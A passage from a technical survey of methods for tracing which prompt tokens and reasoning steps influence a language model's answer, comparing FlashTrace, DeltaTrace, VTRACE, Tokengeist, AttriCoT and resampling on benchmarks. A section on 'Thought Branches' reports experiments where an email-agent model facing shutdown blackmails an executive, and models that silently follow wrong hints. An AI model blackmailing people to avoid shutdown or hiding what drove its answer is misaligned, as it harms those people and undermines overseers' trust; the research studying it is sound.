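The program adds up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and handles the long vector only once per source token. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a target span of 1,000 tokens, the work per source token falls from about 4.1 million steps to about 5,100.

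Adding the vectors first loses some detail, because contributions that point in opposite directions at two target tokens can cancel out. Pan and colleagues saw no sign that this harmed their results. They found that FlashTrace does worse when many tokens each supply a little of the evidence, and that formatting and connecting words sometimes receive too much credit. In such cases, they recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

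### Passing credit back in hops

Scoring a span quickly doesn't stop the reasoning from absorbing credit, so FlashTrace repeats the calculation. The first pass explains the answer and gives every token in the prompt and the reasoning a share of the credit. The second pass explains the reasoning, with each token weighted by the share it has just received. Each pass after the first is a hop, and the final score of the prompt's tokens is

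$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Here $w^{(k)}$ contains the prompt tokens' shares from pass $k$, counting from zero, and $\rho_k$ is the total share that pass $k$ gave to the reasoning.

CAGE's edge weights for Tom's problem show how far one hop traces the answer back. The first pass starts at G3, "The answer is 10", and gives 0.1 to P3 (the 2 he gives away) and 0.9 to G2, "12 − 2 = 10". One hop then splits G2's 0.9 between P3, with weight 0.4, and G1, "3 × 4 = 12", with weight 0.6. P3 now has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 and G1 has the other 0.54. The boxes and apples still have nothing, and a second hop would divide G1's 0.54 between them.

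Pan and colleagues use one hop in their main experiments. One hop may suffice more often than Tom's problem suggests, because the answer's tokens can attend directly to the prompt as well as to the reasoning.

### How well does FlashTrace work?

FlashTrace was first tested on RULER, a benchmark that hides evidence at known places in a text. Some tasks require the model to find several numbers scattered through unrelated essays, and others require it to follow a chain of assignments, such as X1 = 5 and X2 = X1. RULER also includes HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. The table gives the share of evidence tokens that each method ranked in the top tenth of prompt tokens. IFR (Information Flow Routes) uses the same kind of score as FlashTrace, but for one output token at a time.

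| Task | FlashTrace | IFR | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 numbers | 48.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% |
| Find 8 numbers | 7.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Chain of 4 assignments | 75.5% | 25.3% | 2.7% |
| Chain of 10 assignments | 51.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| HotpotQA | 38.4% | 26.8% | 32.9% |

FlashTrace's large lead over IFR on chains of assignments depends heavily on how the ranking is scored. When Liang and colleagues repeated the test with four assignments but ranked only tokens in the passage itself, IFR found 70.1% of the evidence in the top tenth, and FlashTrace with three hops found 68.3%. IFR probably did worse in the original test because its highest scores went to the question and instructions, leaving little room for the evidence in the top tenth. The deletion test on this task also showed no advantage for FlashTrace, with a RISE area of 0.110 against 0.102 for IFR (lower is better).

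On MATH, a set of competition problems harder than those used to test CAGE, FlashTrace's RISE area was 0.348 and IFR's was 0.354. On MorehopQA, they were 0.128 and 0.146. Each test used 100 questions that Qwen-3 8B had answered correctly. The comparison somewhat favours FlashTrace because the deletion test tracked the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, whereas the other methods explained only the answer.

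The gain on MorehopQA doesn't come from tracing back through the reasoning. Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops:

| Hops | RISE area | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the changes in probability. One hop improves MAS by about 2% and makes the RISE area very slightly worse. These differences are tiny, although Pan and colleagues call the improvement significant, and FlashTrace was already ahead of IFR without any hops. Absorption may matter less in a deletion test because the test uses only the prompt's tokens. If the reasoning receives 90% of the credit and the remaining 10% still ranks the prompt's tokens correctly, the RISE area is unaffected.

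The evidence for FlashTrace's speed is stronger. For a 5,000-token reply to a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds and IFR took over 38 minutes. The claim that FlashTrace is more than 130 times faster comes from this comparison. The speedup is much smaller when there is less output to explain. On HotpotQA texts of 2,048 tokens, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds and IFR took 5.1. AttnLRP took only 1.2 seconds but did far worse in the deletion test.

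Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2, but its RISE area was about 10% larger (lower is better). That tradeoff is reasonable for a first look at a long reply, though someone investigating a single important answer might prefer to wait the extra ten seconds.

### Dividing one difference among the tokens

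DeltaTrace, from Liang and colleagues, keeps the sign of each token's influence and doesn't need hops. It runs the model twice over the same stored reply, once with the real prompt and once with all the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the reply's log-probability between the two runs, $\Delta F$, among those tokens.

To do so, DeltaTrace works backward through the network as a gradient calculation does, but instead of the slope at one point it uses the secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the earlier toy model, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, but the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 2. The secant slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the full output change of 1. Integrated gradients also accounts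 for the full change, but it has to sample points along the way.

Attention is harder because it multiplies a weight by a value, and both can change. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 2, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace credits each with its own change multiplied by the average of the other. The value's share is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and the weight's share is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which add up to the full increase of 1.0.

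At the start of the network, every token $i$ has an embedding displacement $\Delta e_i$, the difference between its real embedding and that of the end-of-text token. The backward pass supplies a slope $m_i$ for each number in the embedding. Multiplying the slopes by the displacements and adding up the products gives the token's score:

$$A_i = \langle m_i, \Delta e_i \rangle, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

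The scores are in nats and always add up exactly to the measured difference. How that total is divided among the tokens depends partly on conventions, such as how to share the change in a product among its factors, so another convention could give different scores with the same total.

DeltaTrace deals with absorption by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. P1, "Tom has 3 boxes", gets credit because it made G1 more likely, and G1 is now part of the text being explained. But this changes the question, because a phrase can get credit for a remark that the answer didn't depend on, as in an unweighted sum over the lines of the reply. DeltaTrace also scores only prompt tokens, so it doesn't supply the edges between lines of reasoning that an influence graph needs.

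Liang and colleagues tested it on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B. FlashTrace used one hop for the RISE figures and three for finding evidence.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 numbers | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| Find 8 numbers | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7% | 13.6% |
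| Chain of 4 assignments | 0.110 | 0.101 | 68.3% | 71.3% |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MorehopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the smallest RISE area of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. On Qwen3.5-9B, a model that combines attention with another form of memory, it beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 tasks and on MAS in 12. It was about as fast as FlashTrace with one hop (11.4 seconds versus 12.2 over 16 examples) and used slightly less memory.

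The improvements on MATH and MorehopQA are large, but the deletion test suits DeltaTrace well. Like DeltaTrace, it replaces tokens with the end-of-text token and measures the probability of the whole reply. DeltaTrace's scores divide up the difference between the two ends of the test's curve. On the task with eight numbers, DeltaTrace found more of the hidden numbers but did worse in the deletion test, so the two kinds of evidence can disagree. Neither RISE nor MAS checks the negative scores separately by deleting only the tokens that supposedly made the reply less likely.

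### A few hops or every path

Instead of stopping after a set number of hops, VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, adds up every path between two tokens, as CAGE does between sentences. It gives less weight to longer paths:

$$R = \gamma \widehat{W} + \gamma^2 \widehat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \widehat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

Here $\widehat{W}$ contains the direct weights between all pairs of tokens, divided by the largest weight in the table. The damping factor $\gamma$ applies once for every edge, so if $\gamma$ is 0.5, a path with three edges keeps an eighth of its weight. Unlike CAGE's shares, VTRACE's scores don't add up to a fixed total.

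Applying this formula to CAGE's weights for Tom's problem shows what damping does. The table gives each phrase's share of the credit that reaches the prompt:

| γ | P1 (boxes) | P2 (apples) | P3 (gives away 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the shares match CAGE's, because the largest weight is also 0.9 and the two cancel out. Stronger damping moves credit from the boxes and apples to P3, which has shorter paths to the answer. No weight in $\widehat{W}$ is larger than 1, so with $\gamma$ at 0.5 a path of ten edges keeps less than 0.1% of its credit. A fact that the model uses at the start of a long argument could then receive almost no credit, even if everything later depends on it. Damping still has a purpose, because every extra edge is another chance for a wrong weight to misdirect credit.

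In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, a model answers a question about a picture. The relevant region ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st along the single strongest path, and 2nd when VTRACE added up all paths. Many weak paths together can therefore matter more than one strong path. The example doesn't show whether a few hops are enough, because each of FlashTrace's hops follows all the reasoning tokens at once. On MorehopQA, extra hops after the first made FlashTrace slightly worse. VTRACE did better than FlashTrace and six other methods in deletion tests. But it also rescales the scores of images and text, so these results don't show how much adding up the paths helped.

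### Tracing a conversation turn by turn

In a conversation with an AI agent, influence can also pass through other software. The agent writes a tool call, such as a request to look up a booking, and receives the data in a tool result. Tokengeist, by Tang and colleagues, traces these conversations using whole turns as nodes. A turn is either the system prompt, which contains the agent's instructions, or one message from the user, the model or a tool.

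Tokengeist starts at a chosen phrase in one of the agent's messages. An attribution method scores each earlier sentence, and a turn's score is that of its highest-scoring sentence. Tokengeist keeps the top three turns, then treats each according to who wrote it:

- At a user message or system prompt, the trace stops, because the text came from outside the model.
- At a message from the agent, the procedure starts again, now explaining that whole message.
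- At a tool result, the trace follows a fixed edge to the message in which the agent made the call, then continues from there. The edge needs no measurement because the model didn't write the result.

The trace can go back at most eight steps. Tokengeist then prunes the graph by comparing the edges that lead back from each turn and keeping only those that score at least 85% as high as the strongest. If the edges to three earlier turns scored 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, the cut-off would be 0.085 and Tokengeist would remove the third edge.

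CAGE multiplies weights along a path, so a weight of 0.4 has to mean the same thing everywhere in the graph. Tokengeist only compares scores within a single step, so it suits methods whose scores have no fixed scale, such as AT2. However, it does not propagate influence, so the result shows which turns led to which but not how much of the final phrase each turn accounts for.

In the airline conversation described earlier, the agent promised the insurance refund in turn 28. One-step attribution traces that promise only to turn 27, the cancellation message. Tokengeist continues back to the eligibility decision in turn 24 and then to its two sources: the customer's health reason in turn 23 and the tool result with the insurance field in turn 9. The fixed edge leads from that result to the agent's tool call, and the trace continues back through the lookups to turn 3, where the customer supplied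 a user ID.

The trace ends at turns 3 and 23, but someone checking the promise should also read turn 9, where the airline's database returned the insurance information. The agent used the user ID only to find the right record. Tokengeist keeps turn 9 in the graph as an intermediate step, although for this purpose it is an original source.

### How much does recursion add?

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark, MTCABench, with 3,970 phrases to explain in 685 conversations. Of these, 109 cover tasks such as banking and hotel booking, and 576 are simulated airline and retail support conversations from a collection called TauBench. Each phrase has a reference graph of the earlier turns that influenced it, with chains of up to 17 steps.

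Source recall is the share of a reference graph's original sources that a method reaches. With averaged attention as the scorer, one-step attribution had a source recall of 11–38%, compared with 82–94% for Tokengeist, across four open models with up to 8 billion parameters and both sets of conversations. The improvement can depend heavily on the scorer. With AttnTrace, which averages attention over random samples of the text, source recall for Phi-4-mini on TauBench rose only from 27.7% to 38.3%.

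The table shows how much of the gain on TauBench came from the fixed edge for tools and how much from the rest of the trace. Edge F1 measures whether the graph has the right connections, and falls if it misses edges or includes wrong ones. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Source of the scores | Source recall: one step | With fixed edge | Full trace | Edge F1: one step | With fixed edge | Full trace |
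|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 15.4% | 16.2% | 86.9% | 18.8% | 30.4% | 52.5% |
| AT2 | 19.9% | 20.9% | 86.2% | 18.1% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| AttnTrace | 28.1% | 32.1% | 64.8% | 11.8% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| ContextCite | 24.0% | – | 78.2% | 17.1% | – | 48.6% |
| Similarity of wording | 39.8% | – | 76.5% | 10.3% | – | 14.7% |

The fixed edge improves the connections but barely helps the trace reach the original sources, so most of the gain in source recall comes from recursion. Some of this gain comes from how the comparison is set up, because one-step attribution can return at most three turns, while a full trace continues until it reaches the user or the system prompt, or runs out of steps.

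The method in the last row compares the meanings of sentences and uses no information from inside the model, yet with recursion it reaches 76.5% of the sources. A method can therefore score well on source recall without detecting any influence. The sentence-comparison method has an edge F1 of only 14.7%, against 52.5% for averaged attention, so attention does add information about the route. But even the better graphs contain many wrong or missing edges.

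Tang and colleagues argue that one-step attribution fails because of indirect influence, and not just because conversations are long. In the smaller set of conversations, it recovered 65% of direct sources within four turns of the phrase and 32% of those ten or more turns away. Among sources within four turns, it recovered only 30% of those two or three steps back in the reference graph. This supports their explanation, but on TauBench distance alone lowered recovery just as sharply, from 59% to 19% of direct sources.

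### Where the reference graphs came from

Language models chose the phrases in the benchmark and drafted all the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 selected phrases that it could trace clearly to an earlier turn, which may have left out difficult cases. GPT-5.4 and three newer OpenAI models then independently drew a graph for each phrase. Tang and colleagues settled most of the final graphs by majority vote among the three newer models. Three authors reviewed GPT-5.4's graphs for 100 phrases, and people decided the graphs for the roughly 44 phrases (1.1%) on which no two models agreed closely. No one drew a complete graph by hand. Agreement among four models from one company is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated annotators, because related models may make the same mistakes.

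Even perfect annotators, working only from the text, could have seen that the promise in turn 28 fits the decision in turn 24, but not whether the model had used that decision. The reference graphs therefore record where the information could have come from. This is closer to the corroborative attribution described earlier, which identifies supporting text, than to the contributive attribution that an influence graph is meant to provide. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes.

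GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages in TauBench, but its attention weights aren't public, so Tang and colleagues fed the conversations to open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and used their attention instead. Tokengeist can therefore be used on conversations from closed models, but the attention scores show which turns Llama attends to when it processes the promise. GPT-4.1 may have relied on something else when it wrote the promise, including what it learned in training about travel insurance.

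To check this, Llama and Qwen rewrote the agent's messages and then explained their own text. Recursion still helped. For Llama on TauBench with averaged attention, it raised source recall from 31.3% to 89.3%. The test included only the 398 of 3,099 phrases whose whole chain in the reference graph survived the rewriting, and it used the same reference graphs as before. It shows that a model's attention to its own text matches the annotators about as well as its attention to someone else's, but it doesn't show that either match reveals a cause.

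ContextCite comes closer to a causal test because it hides sentences and measures how the probability of the text changes. Its graphs agreed with the reference graphs almost as well as those from averaged attention, which suggests that the routes matter to the open models that read the conversations. In a timing test on Qwen, though, ContextCite took 70 seconds per TauBench trace, compared with roughly one second for attention. For GPT-4.1, the trace from turn 28 gives an overseer a good list of turns to check, but it can't show that the agent would have withheld the promise if the insurance field in turn 9 had been empty.

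## Does the graph show what a different prompt would have produced?

An influence graph doesn't show whether the airline's agent would have withheld the refund promise if the insurance field had been empty, because fixed-text scoring keeps the reply the model already wrote. Finding that out would require emptying the field and letting the agent write its later messages again.

The effect of "Tom has 3 boxes" (P1) on "The answer is 10" (G3) can therefore mean three different things. Its direct influence is close to zero, because "12 − 2 = 10" stays in view. Its propagated influence is the credit that CAGE passes back to it through G1 and G2. The total effect is the change in how often the model answers 10 when it writes a fresh reply without P1. A fresh reply may never reach 12, because nothing in the prompt gives the number of boxes. Suppose the model answers 10 in 93% of its replies to the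 full prompt and in 7% of its replies without P1:

| Quantity | What happens to G1 and G2 | Effect of P1 on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence | They stay on the page | About 0 nats |
| Propagated influence | They stay, and credit passes back through them | 0.27 of the credit |
| Total effect | The model writes new lines | 10 becomes 86 percentage points less likely |

Direct influence and the total effect are measured, whereas the 0.27 is calculated from the edges. It shows where P1 ranks among the sources of the answer, but it doesn't predict what would happen without P1 or if the prompt said 5 boxes. With 5 boxes, the model would probably write "5 × 4 = 20" and answer 18, and the graph has no node for either line.

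Direct influence also depends on a slightly strange scenario, in which P1 is gone but the text still contains "3 × 4 = 12", which the model would be unlikely to write without the 3. Mahale (2026) examines this problem in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, using a small simulated agent. When the experiment changed one of the agent's early actions and held a later one fixed, the agent would have taken that later action only about a tenth of the time. Mahale recommends reporting this probability next to any estimate of direct influence.

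### When multiplying edges works

Multiplying edges along a path can recover a total effect. In a shortened version of Tom's problem, the model writes one line of working, either "3 × 4 = 12" or something else, and then answers. Suppose it writes the correct line 95% of the time with P1 and 5% without it. After the correct line it answers 10 in 98% of replies, and after any other line in 2%. P1 then raises the probability of the correct line by 0.90, and the correct line raises the probability of answering 10 by 0.96. The product is 0.864. This matches P1's total effect, which is the difference between the probability of answering 10 with P1 (0.932) and without it (0.068).

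The general rule for linear effects is

$$m = ax, \quad y = cm + dx \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{total effect of } x \text{ on } y = ac + d$$

where $x$ is the phrase, $m$ is the intermediate line and $y$ is the answer. The path through $m$ contributes $ac$ and the direct edge contributes $d$. This requires $c$ to be the same whatever $x$ is, so the line must matter equally with and without the phrase.

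The rule fails for log-probabilities even in this simple case. The two edges are 2.9 and 3.9 nats, and their product is 11.5, but the answer's log-probability changes by only 2.6 nats. Multiplying CAGE's shares avoids such large numbers, but the product is still not a change in probability.

Self-correction also makes the graph a poor guide to what a different prompt would produce. Suppose the model rereads the prompt before answering, so that with P1 in view it answers 10 in 60% of the replies where the line is wrong. The total effect of P1 rises to 0.893. But the line now appears to matter less, because with the full prompt it changes the answer's probability by only 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. The path therefore gets 0.90 × 0.38 = 0.34, less than half of the total effect, and the direct edge adds nothing. The graph underestimates the effect because its edges are measured with the full prompt,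 where the model can correct a wrong line, and the model can't do this once P1 is removed.

Some models do recover this way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by corrupting one step of a chain of thought, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason, self-checking stopped some of the errors from spreading.

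Another problem is that an edge from G1 to G2 compares G1 with a gap. If we deleted P1 from the prompt and ran the model again, it would write some other line there instead of leaving a gap. If that line were "5 × 4 = 20", it would push the next line towards 18, whereas a gap wouldn't push it towards any particular number.

A total effect of zero doesn't prove that a phrase did nothing, either. Mahale's simulated agent retrieves a 0 or a 1, and a later step copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. If the later step reversed the value and the rerun reuses the original random draws, changing the retrieved value raises one of the two values and lowers the other by the same amount. The total effect on those runs is exactly zero, although the direct effect has a size of 0.25.

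### What AttriCoT's equations measure

AttriCoT, the method from Wei and colleagues, makes an explicitly causal claim while using only fixed-text scoring. It divides the prompt into units $x_1, \dots, x_S$ and the reply into units $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and gives each unit of the reply its own equation:

$$\frac{1}{n_t} \ln \Pr(y_t \mid \text{earlier units}) = \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + u_t$$

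Here $n_t$ is the number of tokens in $y_t$, and $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the analyst has deleted it. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the influence of each earlier unit, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ stands for everything else. AttriCoT fits the coefficients by least squares to leave-one-out measurements. These measurements take $S + T$ passes, plus one for the intact text if its probabilities weren't saved.

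The fitting step changes nothing in the standard version. Take G1, with the total log-probabilities from the earlier example instead of averages per token. The equations for the full prompt and for the prompt without P1 are

$$-0.51 = \gamma + \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3$$
$$-2.01 = \gamma + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $\alpha_1 = 1.5$, which is the leave-one-out weight. The same subtraction gives $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$. Deleting G2 or G3 leaves the score of G1 unchanged, so those passes add no information. With four unknowns and four distinct measurements, the formula fits the measurements perfectly. The formula allows for a penalty that would shrink the coefficients, but Wei and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments. Their coefficients are therefore the drops in average log-probability that leave-one-out measures.

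The constant shows how little the data support the formula beyond single deletions. Wei and colleagues interpret it as the log-probability of a unit with nothing before it. With the scores from CAGE's table (1.5, 1.5 and −0.5), the constant is −3.01, so a model given an empty prompt would write "3 × 4 = 12" about 5% of the time. That is far too high for such a specific line, and the model was never run on an empty prompt to check it.

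The equations also can't be chained. In an ordinary structural causal model, one equation's output can be an input to another. G1's equation produces a log-probability, but G2's equation takes as input only whether G1 is present in the text. If deleting P1 lowers G1's log-probability by 1.5 nats, that drop can't be entered into G2's equation. AttriCoT's causal claim is sound because deleting a unit is a real intervention, but it is narrow because each coefficient measures only that unit's direct influence on one stored line. Wei and colleagues call this local causality and distinguish it from effects on the range of replies a model might write.

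They tested AttriCoT on maths, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They ran a deletion test on each unit of the reply, removing up to a fifth of the earlier units. Their curve tracks the fall in log-probability, so here a larger area is better. One rival was a masking method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which ranks sentences by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that their removal causes. The others asked a language model to rank the units. The table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using the better of two versions of the masking method and the best prompted ranking for each model:

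| Model that wrote the reasoning | AttriCoT | Masking | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

Wei and colleagues report gains on this dataset of up to 15–30% over masking and 70–165% over prompting. Over the strongest masking and prompting methods in the table, the gains are 3–19% and 41–131%. AttriCoT beat masking in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its one loss was on the logic puzzles, where it otherwise won by less than 4%. Part of its lead comes from the test, which tracks the same log-probability that AttriCoT uses for its ranking. A version that also deletes random pairs of units takes twice as many passes but improved the GSM8K scores by less than 1%.

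### Letting the model write again

Resampling measures total effects. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 new continuations from the point just before each sentence in a chain of thought, and compared their final answers with those of continuations that kept the sentence. Often the model replaces a sentence with another that says the same thing, which reveals little about whether the content mattered. They therefore count only continuations in which the new sentence $T_i$ differs enough in meaning from the original $S_i$:

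$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S_i)\,\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

They studied 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for competition problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step affected the answer more than those that did calculations or recalled facts. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five sixes, which would give 20, and its chance of being right fell steadily. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once,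 missed this sentence's effect because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

The same paper compares total effects, measured by resampling, with direct effects. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The rank correlation between these scores and the resampling scores averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They take this as support for both measures, since the two capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. But it also means direct effects are a poor guide to what would happen if the model generated the text again.

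Resampling can also supply edges, by measuring how much more often a later sentence appears, in similar words, when an earlier one is kept. Such an edge already includes every indirect route between the two sentences, so multiplying these edges along paths and adding up the products would count the same influence several times.

This takes a lot of compute because it requires so many continuations. The chains of thought averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each about half as long as the original chain, testing one chain means generating roughly 30 million tokens. AttriCoT would process about 600,000 tokens for the same chain and generate none. Measuring only the effects of the prompt's phrases takes far fewer continuations. For Tom's problem, 100 replies to the full prompt and 100 with each of the three phrases removed make 400 short replies. In a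 long prompt, a graph can narrow down which phrases are worth testing this way.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used 50 continuations per step to measure the change in the probability of reaching the original answer. Unlike a divergence, this change can be positive or negative. Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare, and fewer replies to easy problems contained any. In one reply, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important on the page, but the first had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

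A step can get a low score from resampling even when the answer depends on it. If the model deletes "3 × 4 = 12" and writes again from the same prompt, it will almost certainly write the line again, so the line seems unimportant even if the model can't reach 10 without it. Mahale likewise notes that when a step always turns out the same way, a score of zero means that nothing was measured. Scores also depend on which outcomes are compared. In Mahale's simulation, subtracting the original outcome from the average of the reruns gave the same score, −0.50, to the decisive retrieval and to a step with no connection to the outcome. Bogdan and colleagues and Du and colleagues avoid this by comparing the averages of two sets of continuations, which are the same when a step is useless.

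### Ideas that come back

When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, its idea can reappear later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere later in the reasoning, and counting how many attempts this takes. It then measures the sentence's importance using only the continuations where the idea does not reappear.

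They applied this to a test in which a model acting as a company's email agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Ordinary resampling gave similar importance to every kind of sentence. When they excluded continuations in which the removed idea returned, sentences that planned the blackmail were more important than the others. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. This is surprising because an explanation based on the text alone would probably have started with those statements. But continuations in which a plan never returns may also differ in other ways, so the plan may not account for the whole effect.

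The effect also depends on the kind of edit. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. Deleting a span to measure an edge is also a change the model wouldn't have made, so it may distort edge weights in a similar way.

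Another of their experiments comes close to directly testing paths through written reasoning. They asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 replies that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first few sentences of each chain of thought to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Because the new prompt didn't contain the hint, the hint could only have influenced the answer through the moved sentences. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so a graph that keeps only its heaviest edges could miss such influence.

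In a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues estimated how much of a prompt's influence passes through the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B the same CVs under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. On average, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men. This figure comes from a regression rather than resampling, and the link was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs. Such percentages can also be hard to interpret because, as Mahale points out, the indirect part can exceed 100% of the total when direct and indirect effects oppose each other.

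### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A model may continue to reason after its answer has stopped changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. In most cases, one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, accounted for most of the rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences often expressed doubt or checked the result, but the answer stayed the same.

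To test the boundary, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems and made it answer again:

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the correct working was still there when the researchers changed text after the boundary, but when they changed text before it, they removed all the later text and left the model nothing to correct itself with. Changing half of the later numbers also altered the answer in 28% of runs, so this text still affects the answer, even if the model seldom needs it. Scalena and colleagues warn that making a model answer may cause it to commit to an answer earlier than it otherwise would, and that the later text may have uses that their test doesn't detect.

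An answer can be predictable from the prompt before it is settled. Du and colleagues found that switching on extended reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of replies likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%. They conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But their continuations include all the reasoning that follows, so the model may still need to write the working each time. In Tom's problem, 10 is predictable from the prompt alone, but it may be settled only once the model has written G2.

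Lines after the boundary can still have edges with large weights. Suppose the model adds "Check: 3 × 4 − 2 = 10" between G2 and G3. The answer might then depend on the check with a weight of 0.5, on G2 with 0.4 and on P3 with 0.1. If the check gets 0.3 of its weight from P1, 0.3 from P2, 0.2 from P3 and 0.2 from G2, CAGE's method gives the three phrases shares of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. These are close to the original 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46 because the check uses the same facts, but half of the credit now passes through a line that the model could have left out.

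The shares are wrong if the later line mentions something new. If the prompt said that Tom has a dog and the model wrote in its check that the dog doesn't matter, a weight of 0.2 on the edge between the dog and the check would give the dog 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the credit for the answer. This may happen in practice. Wei and colleagues found that the prompt's relative influence falls early in the reasoning and then rises again, usually peaking between half and four fifths of the way through the reply. They suspect that the models are checking their answers against the question, though they haven't confirmed it.

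An analyst could deal with this by finding the boundary first and tracing back from there instead of from the final line. This takes one extra answer per sentence, far fewer than full resampling needs. In the hexadecimal problem, the trace would start near the calculation that first gives 19. It should lead back to sentence 13 if removing the decision to convert to decimal makes that calculation less likely.

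## How is faithfulness tested, and do the tests work?

Deletion tests have decided most of the comparisons between methods so far. Like related tests, they alter the prompt according to a method's scores and measure how the output changes. The results also depend on choices that have little to do with the explanation, such as what researchers put in place of the deleted words, how many words they delete at once and which part of the reply they score.

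### Removing the important words, or keeping only those

Suppose a method picks a set of words $r$ from a prompt $x$, and $M$ is the probability that the model gives to the output. The two simplest tests are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = M(x) - M(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = M(x) - M(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the chosen words from the prompt lowers the output's probability, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how much keeping only those words lowers it. A value near zero is good, because the chosen words alone then make the output about as likely as the whole prompt does.

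The table adds some invented probabilities to the earlier ones for G1, the line "3 × 4 = 12" in Tom's problem.

| Phrases left in the prompt | Probability of G1 |
|---|---|
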